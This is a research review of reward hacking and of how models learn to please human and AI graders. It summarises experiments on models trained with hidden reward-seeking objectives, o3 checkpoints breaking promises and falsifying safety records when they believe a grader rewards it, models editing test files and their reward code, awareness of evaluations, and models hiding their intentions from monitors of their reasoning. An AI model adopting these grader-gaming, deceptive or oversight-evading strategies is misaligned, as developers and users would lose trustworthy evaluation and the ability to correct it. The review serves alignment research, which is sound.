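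No follow-up from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either text experiment with human raters. The closest successor to the maths experiment is Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), which addresses the accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues gave up for clarity. Their prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct.

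Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems, then trained a second to rewrite the first model's solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals. A prover trained with a method similar to that of Kirchner and colleagues was correct only 22.3% of the time in the same tests.

The rewritten solutions were generally shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check. The second model also kept the first model's wrong answers, about 43% of the total, and tidier writing could make those errors either easier to find or more convincing.

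*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may carry out even a prescribed check incorrectly. A proof that a game produces a sound verifier therefore guarantees nothing about a person who replaces the verifier.

Related work on LLM judges gives further reason to test people directly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels on 80% of a small set used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for reward hacking by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the policy's answers, and acknowledges that this judge's grades are not ground truth. The method can reveal exploits that work on only one of the two judges, but it can't show whether those exploits would work on people.

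## Does a model learn to please graders in general, or a separate trick for each?

Even if an exploit fails on a second grader, the policy may be able to switch to one that works. How easily it can switch depends on what it learned from the first grader.

Exposure can explain how a policy learns separate habits, such as padding, without any information about the grader. The policy may instead have learned a general aim of pleasing the grader, and use information about that grader to work out how.

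Suppose developers train a policy against an LLM judge that accepts false claims of having checked the answer, then release it to users. If the policy learned only the habit of making those claims, it will keep making them until further training removes them. If it learned a general aim of pleasing whoever judges its answers, and its training text taught it that people like compliments, it might start complimenting users straight away.

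To test whether a model has learned to please graders in general or a separate trick for each, researchers change what the model believes about its grader without rewarding any new behaviour. "Belief" here means information that the model has absorbed and that affects what it does.

### A model that exploited errors it had only read about

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a model the general aim of pleasing graders. They mainly wanted to see whether teams of auditors at Anthropic and elsewhere could discover this aim, but building the model also tested how exploits generalize.

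Researchers invented 52 errors and attributed them to reward models, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and numbers with a needless decimal place ("31.0 days"). They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 520,000 artificial news articles, research abstracts and other documents that presented these errors as real and unwelcome to users. Next, they trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first on examples and then through reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model. They held out the other five.

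The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it could. The rates start above zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway.

| Stage | The 47 trained errors | The 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After training on examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

When Marks and colleagues repeated the process without the documents, exploitation of the held-out errors reached only 20%. Habits learned from the other 47 errors therefore can't explain most of the increase. The model also needed the documents' information about what reward models score highly.

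One of the held-out errors was the reward model's supposed preference for compliments to the user in Chinese-language answers. A model that exploited it would compliment the user to get a higher reward. A reader couldn't tell from the answer alone whether the model was trying to please the user or the reward model.

The experiment shows that a model can learn a general aim from particular exploits. It doesn't show that ordinary training teaches one, because Marks and colleagues produced their examples by telling the model to maximise the reward model's score, then deleting that instruction. The documents also tied all 52 errors to the same kind of grader. A few examples of the held-out errors were accidentally included in the training data, but exploitation of those errors still rose in a run that used only reinforcement learning, without the examples.

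Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their model exploited the held-out errors more after training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, but not after training on high-scoring answers alone. Knowing about the errors and seeing examples of exploitation were therefore not enough in this case.

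Sheshadri and colleagues also found a feature, a recurring pattern of activity inside the model, that became active during several unrelated exploits, such as adding needless decimal places, recommending films and reminding people to vote. It was also active when the model read the documents about reward models. This suggests that the model had linked the exploits to one another and to the grader. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text in the original model, and the researchers did not report testing whether it caused the exploits.

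### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking that nobody had deliberately built into a model. They studied four checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. None had received safety training.

They began with choices of coding style that make no difference to whether a program works, such as single or double quotation marks. For each choice, they trained two copies of a checkpoint on artificial documents. One copy learned that an automated grader preferred single quotation marks while users preferred double ones, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described these preferences but never showed an AI model acting on them. Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

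grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

A positive gap means the model followed the grader's preference over the users' preference. The two had to conflict because a model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that European law required a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, so it adopted the style.

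Højmark and colleagues compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during o3's training in all three comparisons. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. If later checkpoints had only become better at learning from the documents, those gaps should have grown too.

The method also worked fairly well on models with known aims. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

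### Breaking a promise for the grader

Højmark and colleagues then tested a higher-stakes choice. The model could finish a programming task only with a certain tool, but to get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

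| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewarded finishing. The large difference therefore came mainly from the other copy, which became much more honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. This fits a model that already acted as though graders reward finished tasks. A reward-seeking model can therefore behave well for as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

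In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that its answers usually scored well if they passed the tests, so it made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it was striking, but in a second test, where the model could falsify safety records, beliefs about the grader again made little difference to the early checkpoint and a large difference to the late one.

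These results come from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. The documents about honesty also described situations much like the test, which may have made them easy to apply. o3 received further training before its release, so the 87% doesn't describe the version people used.

### From one exploit to a broader aim

A model that learns to cheat on one kind of test might learn only that trick. To test this, Højmark and colleagues measured the grader gap in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Unit tests provided the reward, and both models had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

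For one choice of coding style, the average gap rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. Learning one trick seems to have made the model more responsive to whatever it believed graders wanted. A habit of editing test files can't explain the increase, because the documents never mentioned that exploit and the choice of style was unrelated to it.

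The other model, Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller increase, from 2 points to 15. Redwood Research had already noticed that this model was slower to become reward-seeking and wrote less about reward in its reasoning. The documents also described OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may have less effect on a model from another company. Similar training can therefore produce the general aim to very different degrees.

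An older experiment suggested that a model that learns to exploit people could go on to exploit programs. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a chance to edit the code that calculated its reward, which it had not been trained to do. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, while a model without the earlier training never did in 100,000. Training the model not to be sycophantic reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

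Flattering a person and rewriting a program are very different exploits, so the spread from one to the other is some evidence of a shared disposition. But it was rare, and the researchers had arranged the tasks to encourage it. The model might also have learned to take any available shortcut, which wouldn't require beliefs about what its grader liked.

### What models write about their graders

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of that reasoning is about the grader. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean a model's thinking about how someone might score or monitor it, when that thinking goes beyond the scenario it was given.

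Metagaming increased during the same stage of o3's training, in tests of both ability and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). In the alignment tests, the model remarked that the situation looked like such a test in 20.6% of samples, up from 2%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. The model also searched more often for a grading program in its files. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in the test with falsified records, metagaming became more common while reasoning length stayed about the same.

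Some of this reasoning was about the type of grader. In one example, the late checkpoint generated reasoning about whether a language model would score how believable its answer was or whether the scoring would look for certain keywords. This distinction would be useful only to a policy that adapts its answer to the grader, rather than one made up only of habits.

But thinking about a grader doesn't always change what a model does. In a test where the model had to report its views to a safety board, it considered more theories about what would be rewarded as training went on, yet it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. A model could also notice the grader and then ignore its preferences.

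Later training reduced metagaming much more in one test than in another. In a programming task that was impossible to complete, metagaming fell only from 62.1% in the late checkpoint to 58.3% in the released o3. In the test with falsified records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to act honestly for better reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

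Asking a model about its motives is unlikely to settle this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some seemed to think the action was allowed. A model may also have no explanation, particularly if it is following a habit.

### Evidence for separate habits

Research on sycophancy gives some support to the view that models learn separate tricks. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of language models when they agreed with a user's false claim, praised the user or agreed with something true. Each behaviour corresponded to a different direction in that activity. Adding or subtracting activity along one direction strengthened or weakened the corresponding behaviour, with little effect on the others.

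If a single desire to please controlled all sycophancy, weakening agreement should probably have weakened praise too. The result fits better with separate habits that training can reinforce independently. But it doesn't rule out a general aim that uses both, just as a model can have separate mechanisms for writing French and German and still choose between them to suit the reader. The experiment changed the behaviours directly, without changing what the models believed about anyone's preferences.

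Sheshadri and colleagues, by contrast, found one feature active across many exploits. Their model had read thousands of documents that attributed those exploits to reward models' errors. Ordinary models may never have had a reason to connect agreement with praise. Exploits may therefore start separate and become linked if a model learns that they please the same grader.

A model's approach could also depend on the setting. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might please users by habit in ordinary chat, but reason about graders in agentic tasks, where it uses tools over many steps, much as it did in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies to real users, far below the rates in OpenAI's agentic tests. But those tests were designed to create difficult conflicts, and the figures come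 from different models, so the kind of task may not explain the difference.

There is also weak evidence of a link between the two settings. According to *why do models task game*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, models that cheat more in agentic tasks also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions in chat, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. The post suggests that some models may have a general tendency to bluff. But the comparison is between models, so the correlation could also arise because some developers train against both problems more carefully than others.

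If the suggestion is right, it would help explain why models flatter human graders but trick automated ones. The difference would come partly from where each kind of grader is used. Users mostly rate chats, where compliments are easy to give, while programs and LLM judges often score agentic work, where the model may be able to find or edit the tests.

### How often do the newest models cheat?

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (May 2026) reported that every leading model it tested exploited badly specified tasks. Grok 4 did so most often and Claude models least often. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate.

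Some newer models cheat very little. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes results that the AI security company Gray Swan published in December 2026, covering 25 scenarios in 11 environments with five repeats of each variant. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), also gives figures for several of the models.

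| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines reward hacking broadly, including crossing boundaries as well as fooling a grader. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates therefore don't measure exploitation of graders alone.

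The wide range shows that a capable model need not cheat often. We can't tell from the rates alone whether the models with low rates care about doing the task properly or have learned that graders now penalize cheating. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare in the stage of o3's training that OpenAI studied, even as the model became more sensitive to beliefs about its grader.

To distinguish these explanations in a new model, researchers could repeat the test by Højmark and colleagues, but some models may recognize it. When Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preferences in the prompt instead of instilling them through training, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and followed the user's preference. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Such a model would appear to care about users while still trying to please its grader.

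### Does it matter whether the grader is a person?

If a model has a general aim of pleasing graders, it should respond to its beliefs about what a grader rewards whether the grader is a human or an AI. The ideal test would give two copies of a model the same information about what their grader rewards and vary only whether the grader is a human or an AI. None of the experiments described above did this.

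Højmark and colleagues compared an automated grader with users and company leaders, who were human and did not score the model's work. A model that sided with the grader might have been responding to its power to give rewards, which a human grader would also have. The results therefore show that o3's checkpoints became more sensitive to an automated grader, but not that they would have treated a human grader differently.

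Marks and colleagues came closer in another part of their study. They showed their model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered preference among reward models, such as a liking for the word "riveting". They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer catered to that preference. In other trials, the article reporting the preference attributed it instead to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English.

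By the end of training, the model catered to the preference more often when it belonged to reward models than when it belonged to these groups of people. The original model had made almost no distinction. But the training had specifically taught the model to please reward models, and mathematicians don't usually grade chatbots. The comparison therefore shows that the model hadn't learned to please everyone with a known preference equally, but it doesn't show whether the model would try to please a person who was grading it.

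Marks and colleagues also tried attributing the preferences to chatbot users, but left users out of the comparison group because they expected chatbots to give users' wishes special treatment anyway. That special treatment would complicate any test of whether a model learns to please graders in general, since a model can cater to a user either to get a high rating or because it is supposed to be helpful. A hired rater who scores someone else's conversation would make a better comparison, because the rating would be the model's only reason to please that person.

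Researchers could adapt the set-up in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). The user begins each request by claiming to be one of the model's graders, and an LLM judge checks whether the model's private reasoning treats this claim as a reason to answer. The judge also records whether the model suspects a trick. This matters because if the model doesn't believe the claim, its response doesn't show how it would treat a real human grader.

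## Do the same repairs work for human and AI graders?

People and AI graders share some weaknesses, such as missing evidence, so one repair may help both. Other repairs suit only one kind of grader. For example, a developer can retrain a reward model on thousands of new examples, which would be impractical with people.

A repair that works on a fixed set of answers may still fail in training, where the policy can find any remaining weaknesses. The table shows how researchers have tested the main repairs.

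| Repair | Weakness it addresses | Grader in the test | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time | Haste | People | No |
| Search results and quotations | Missing evidence | People | No |
| AI-written critiques | Overlooked errors | People | No |
| Feedback after the outcome | Approval before the results are known | A model playing users | Yes |
| Retraining on counter-examples | A learned taste for some feature | Reward models | No |
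| Varied or repaired rubrics | Exploitable or missing criteria | LLM judges | Yes |
| Stress tests | Sensitivity to format | LLM judges | Yes |
| A second model as auditor | Misleading cues in the prompt | LLM judges | No |

None of these tests trained a policy on the verdicts of real people whose grading had been repaired.

### More time and better evidence

More time would probably have helped the hurried raters studied by Wen and colleagues, but it isn't always enough. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors from ChatGPT's training pool to review code in which other contractors had planted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. They still caught far fewer of the bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. McAleese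 and colleagues mainly blame the brevity of the human reviews, then gaps in the reviewers' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

Evidence can help people who don't know the subject. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid raters checked sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web and judged each sentence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations.

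Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts removed the benefit. Raters did better when the fact-checker was right but worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Showing them two opposing arguments kept them from over-relying on the fact-checker but didn't help them either.

The benefit of evidence also disappeared as raters gained practice. In a later round, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made raters less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep checking whether the assistance still improves accuracy.

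### AI-written critiques

McAleese and colleagues also had CriticGPT review ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of them.

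Some of the difference may come from choosing which answers to recheck rather than from the critiques themselves, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

CriticGPT's main drawback is that it sometimes invents bugs. People using it wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, but they also invented more bugs, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the improved ratings, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

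### Asking for feedback after the outcome

Users often rate advice before they know whether it was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried delaying the rating. In their main experiment, a chatbot helped simulated customers choose between three products. The chatbot could see a full list of features, while the customers had to rely on what it told them. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed and up to 1 if it was suitable and cheap. Buying nothing scored 0.

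When customers rated the chatbot immediately, training raised their satisfaction, but the average value of their purchases fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When customers saw a simulated outcome before rating the chatbot, such as whether the television had 8K resolution, satisfaction and value both rose. The chatbot could no longer gain by exaggerating, because its claims did not affect the simulated outcome.

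This repair was designed for human graders, but the training used an AI grader, with Llama 3.1 70B playing the customers and rating the chatbot. The repair worked because it gave the grader information it had lacked, which could help a person too. In a separate study, real participants made better choices and were more satisfied when they used the chatbot trained this way.

The method needs an outcome that someone can observe or simulate. It is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution, but much harder to find out whether advice about a quarrel was good. Asking people later whether they still approve may not be enough, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that people did not tire of a sycophantic chatbot over three weeks. A developer would need to measure something else, such as whether the quarrel ended.

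### Retraining on counter-examples

Reward models can learn directly from examples of what not to reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs of answers that people had already compared, where neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. They added the feature to the answer people had rejected, then trained the reward model to keep preferring the other one.

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, though the result varied by feature. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

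| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that the reward models already chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, and retraining made them choose such answers even less often. The retrained models are therefore worse at predicting people's choices, but they may be better for a developer who wants less sycophancy.

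The same problem affects any repair that treats human choices as correct. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that adjusts an LLM judge's confidence to match how often people preferred an answer in similar cases, such as pairs where one answer is longer. The method can correct many biases at once, including some that nobody has named, but it can't remove a bias that is also in the human labels.

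Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement rather than trying to match people's preferences. They derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a policy more sycophantic. Because the penalty changes the reward, it could apply whether the preference for agreement began with people or with the reward model. The developer would still need a way to recognise sycophantic answers. Penalties can also have side effects; for example, a penalty on copying led one policy to decline most questions.

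### Changing the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* tests a simple way to make a rubric harder to exploit. At each training step, the method drops a random selection of the criteria, so no single criterion reliably earns the policy a reward. Dropping 30–50% worked best. Scores from a stronger judge rose by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another, and the training judge gave less undeserved credit. A variant that drops similar criteria together did better still, because otherwise a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion can keep rewarding the same behaviour.

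Ignoring criteria doesn't help when the rubric is missing one. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore looks for gaps before training. One model writes a bad answer that satisfies the whole rubric, and another revises the rubric to catch it. For example, if a rubric only requires naming the capital of France, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks.

After up to seven rounds, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method. The figure dropped to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing out bad answers.

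Yang and colleagues then trained three policies with the repaired rubrics and got the best result on 13 of 15 measures. However, GPT-4.1 scored these tests, and Liu and colleagues had trained policies that fooled it, so human ratings would be stronger evidence. The method also needs several model calls per round for every rubric, but it runs only once, before training begins.

A repaired rubric could help human graders too, since it changes the instructions and not the grader. Like an AI grader, a person told to check only the capital might overlook the continent.

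### Stress tests

If an answer loses much of its score when someone changes only its formatting, the grader was probably rewarding the formatting. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, use this idea to monitor training. They rewrite an answer in two ways, one that changes the format and keeps the meaning, and one that changes the content and keeps the format. They then calculate roughly

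format share = score lost by changing format / (score lost by changing format + score lost by changing content)

A high share suggests an exploit. Their full system also tracks whether the judge's scores still agree with people's and checks for invalid reasoning. When it raised an alarm, they lowered the scores of suspect answers by 20%, randomly switched judges or filtered the training data. This raised the share of comparisons in which people preferred the policy's answers from 52.1% to 60.4% and took 2.1% more computation.

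This is relatively strong evidence for a repair, because it comes from training and people judged the results. But the rewriting test caught only 11.7% of sycophantic answers, 14.2% of confident false claims and 18.3% of invented citations, because these problems remain when the format changes. Tracking agreement between the judge and people caught 67–71% of these problems.

That second check works only if the people providing the ratings don't make the same mistake as the judge. In the experiment, annotators had confirmed that the sycophantic answers were bad. If a developer instead used ratings from users who liked the flattery, those ratings would agree with the judge's, and the check could miss the sycophancy.

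### A second model as auditor

In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave one model's reasoning and answer to a second model, which then made the final decision. The first model was always Qwen2.5-72B, and each prompt contained a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people had chosen a certain answer.

GPT-4o was the best auditor for three of the four kinds of cue: majority opinion, claimed expert support and irrelevant information. For sycophancy, where the user suggested an answer, accuracy was slightly lower with GPT-4o than with no auditor (64.0% against 65.5%), while GLM-5 raised it to 89.0%. Choosing the auditor according to the kind of cue gave 88.4% accuracy overall, compared with 82.4% for always using GPT-4o and 80.5% for no auditor.

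A model that resists a bias isn't necessarily good at correcting it in others. Kimi-K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time on its own when told that most people preferred another answer, but only 40% of the time when auditing Qwen's answers. Qwen had been right 83% of the time before the audit, so Kimi must have overturned many correct answers.

Auditing roughly doubles response time, and this method assumes that the developer knows which bias to expect. Replacing the judge may be simpler. Kimi-K2.5 without an auditor averaged 88.6% across the four biases, about as good as Qwen with a specially chosen auditor. But Wang and colleagues designed the method for developers who can't replace their judge.

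Changing the prompt can also help. Soumik (*Judging the Judges*, 2026) asked AI judges to reason through a rubric twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and to call a tie if the verdicts differed. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points, at twice the cost, but did not significantly improve GPT-4o's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

### Combining people and AI graders

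If people and AI graders make different mistakes, using both should catch more errors. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used a majority vote among human raters. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone and 80.6% for people alone. Giving the raters search results and quotations raised the combination's accuracy to 91.3%.

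These answers were fixed, but the arrangement could be risky in training. People never see the answers that the AI grader accepts with high confidence, so a policy could succeed by finding answers that the grader confidently but wrongly accepts.

A stricter arrangement rewards an answer only if both graders accept it. Suppose people accept 30% of wrong answers and an LLM judge accepts 20% (these are invented numbers). The share that both accept is

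pq + correlation × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

where p and q are the two false-positive rates and the correlation measures how strongly the graders' mistakes coincide. If the mistakes are independent, the correlation is zero and both accept 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of wrong answers. If the correlation is 0.5, both accept about 15%. Adding people to the LLM judge then removes only about a quarter of the judge's mistakes.

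The real correlation will depend on the task. In the debates Rahman and colleagues studied, the overlap between people's and GPT-4o's mistakes implies a correlation of roughly 0.2.

### Why the starting figure overstates the protection

The 6% or 15% applies to the wrong answers that the policy writes before training. Training then rewards wrong answers that both graders accept, so these can become more common.

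Suppose that 5% of the policy's wrong answers contain confident padding, and that people accept 90% of these and the judge accepts 80%. Both graders accept unpadded wrong answers less often, so their overall rates are still 30% and 20%. If their mistakes are independent within the padded and unpadded groups, about 8% of all wrong answers pass both graders at the start. If training raises padding to half of the wrong answers, about 38% pass both, and if all the wrong answers contain padding, 72% do. The graders themselves don't change, and the correlation between their mistakes at the start is only about 0.1.

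Requiring both graders to agree still helps, because an exploit that fools only one of them, such as "{", gets no reward. Averaging the two scores would give it half the reward. But to know how much protection remains, a developer would have to keep measuring the joint false-positive rate on the policy's latest answers, using a gold standard independent of both graders.

### When human raters rely on AI help

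AI help can make people more accurate while making them less useful as a second check. In the same invented example, suppose raters can see the LLM judge's verdict and copy it half the time. Their false-positive rate falls from 30% to 25%, because the judge makes fewer of these mistakes than they do. But the share of wrong answers that both the raters and the judge accept rises from 6% to 13%, because raters now repeat many of the judge's mistakes.

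A developer who measured only the raters' accuracy would think the AI's help had worked. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of involving people.

The kind of help therefore matters. Search results and quotations leave the decision to the rater, although an AI that selects them can still omit something. A critique from a model unlike the judge may be safer than one from the judge itself, because similar models may overlook the same errors. Raters could also decide before they see the AI's advice, which Jain and colleagues note has reduced over-reliance in earlier studies.

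## Should the two be analysed together or apart?

Exploits of human and AI graders often need different fixes, which is one reason to analyse the two separately. But a score has the same effect on training whoever gave it, and AI graders trained on human ratings learn some of the raters' mistakes. These are reasons to analyse them together.

### The case for one analysis

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues make the broadest case for analysing all graders together, because they trace every exploit to the same cause, the compression of what people want into a score. They sort exploits by what the policy takes advantage of.

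| What the policy exploits | Examples |
|---|---|
| Surface features of an answer | Length, agreement, formatting |
| Shortcuts in reasoning | Invented reasoning that leads to an accepted answer |
| The evaluator | Text that manipulates a judge |
| The surroundings | Rewritten software tests, misleading camera angles |

The last row puts rewritten tests, which fool a program, together with the kind of camera trick that fooled people watching the simulated robot.

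But a shared process doesn't show that human and AI graders make any of the same errors. If the process alone were enough to put them in one category, that category would also include every imperfect measure used in training, even a program that checks only the final number of a calculation.

Human and AI graders may share errors because, as Wen and colleagues point out, a reward model fitted to human ratings inherits the raters' weaknesses. This could explain why reward models often favour answers that agree with the user. It can't easily explain why some LLM judges accept "{" as an answer, which hardly any rater would have rewarded, or why the reward models tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose jargon more often than people did. Inheritance is therefore a reason to analyse some errors together, but not others.

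Højmark and colleagues offer a reason to analyse the two together. They define a grader broadly, as a reward model in training, an evaluation grader in testing or a monitor after release. They expect further reinforcement learning to encourage policies to work out what the grader rewards, because this strategy scores well in many environments. If a policy has learned this strategy, punishing one bad behaviour may only teach it that graders penalise that behaviour in that setting. Developers who studied each grader separately could miss this common cause.

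However, this definition may not include people, because the paper introduces the grader as an automated process and contrasts its preferences with those of users and developers. And even a policy that tried to please every grader would need different tricks for different graders, so developers would still have to study each grader's weaknesses.

Separate analysis also has a practical drawback. Gehrmann found that less than 10% of citations in research on reward models and evaluation metrics cross between the two fields. Researchers can therefore overlook existing tools. On a test meant for reward models, a small three-year-old translation metric picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, though it did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. All these graders are automated, so the example is only a warning about what could happen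 if people who study human raters and people who study AI judges ignore each other's work.

### Is it worse to fool a person?

Wen and colleagues argue that exploiting people is more harmful than exploiting a reward model, and also harder. If an exploit fools only the reward model, people can still reject the answer. For example, a model trained on a measure of word overlap wrote summaries that scored well but were barely readable. An exploit that also fools people may go unnoticed.

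According to Wen and colleagues, part of the difficulty is that the model being trained receives the reward model's scores but never sees people's ratings. But it doesn't see ratings from any grader outside the training loop, human or AI. This distinction applies less to people when users' clicks help set the reward, as in the GPT-4o update. Graders outside the loop can also be exploited. The refusals that cited an invented policy fooled GPT-4.1, even though it had supplied none of the rewards.

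The argument about harm assumes that someone reads the answer and can see what is wrong with it. Readers can see what is wrong with a refusal to write an essay, but are much less likely to see what is wrong with a padded medical answer. Machines can also catch mistakes that people miss, as GPT-4o did in the debates that Rahman and colleagues studied.

Machine checks can fail once they become part of training. In experiments with simulated users, Williams and colleagues used LLM judges to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped somewhat, but the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation. Wang and colleagues describe a similar result for monitors that read a model's reasoning. These monitors caught more cheating on programming tasks than monitors given only the model's actions, but when their verdicts became part of the reward, models could learn to hide their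 intentions and keep cheating.

Regardless of who notices the mistake, fooling a user can cause harm more directly than fooling an LLM judge. A user who accepts false advice about medication may act on it, whereas a judge that accepts the same advice causes harm only if people later receive such answers. This is a good reason to prioritise exploits that fool users, but it doesn't show that those exploits arise differently.

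### Differences in evidence and repairs

Human and AI graders often have different evidence, as in *Echo-N1*, where the reward model was given only the reply. But developers control much of this difference. When Pan and colleagues hid the earlier drafts from their AI judge, its scores stayed close to people's. Differences that developers can remove by changing the prompt are a weak basis for treating human and AI graders as separate categories.

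Some differences in how the two kinds of grader can be repaired are harder to remove. A longer deadline, for example, may help a human grader but does nothing for a reward model. Other repairs could help either kind, so a developer needs only partly separate lists of repairs. Needing partly separate lists is a weaker conclusion than saying that the two kinds of grader fail for different reasons.

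Dividing graders into people and machines may also be too coarse. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who criticise the reading experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, call feedback from hired annotators "importantly different from user feedback". They accept that training on users' approval has encouraged misleading behaviour in real products, but doubt that the experiment shows much about ordinary training on annotators' ratings. Carroll also co-wrote the simulated-user study with Williams, so the two papers aren't independent support for this distinction.

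AI graders also differ from one another. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which combining several reward models substantially reduced reward hacking, which suggests that some exploits depend on the quirks of a single model.

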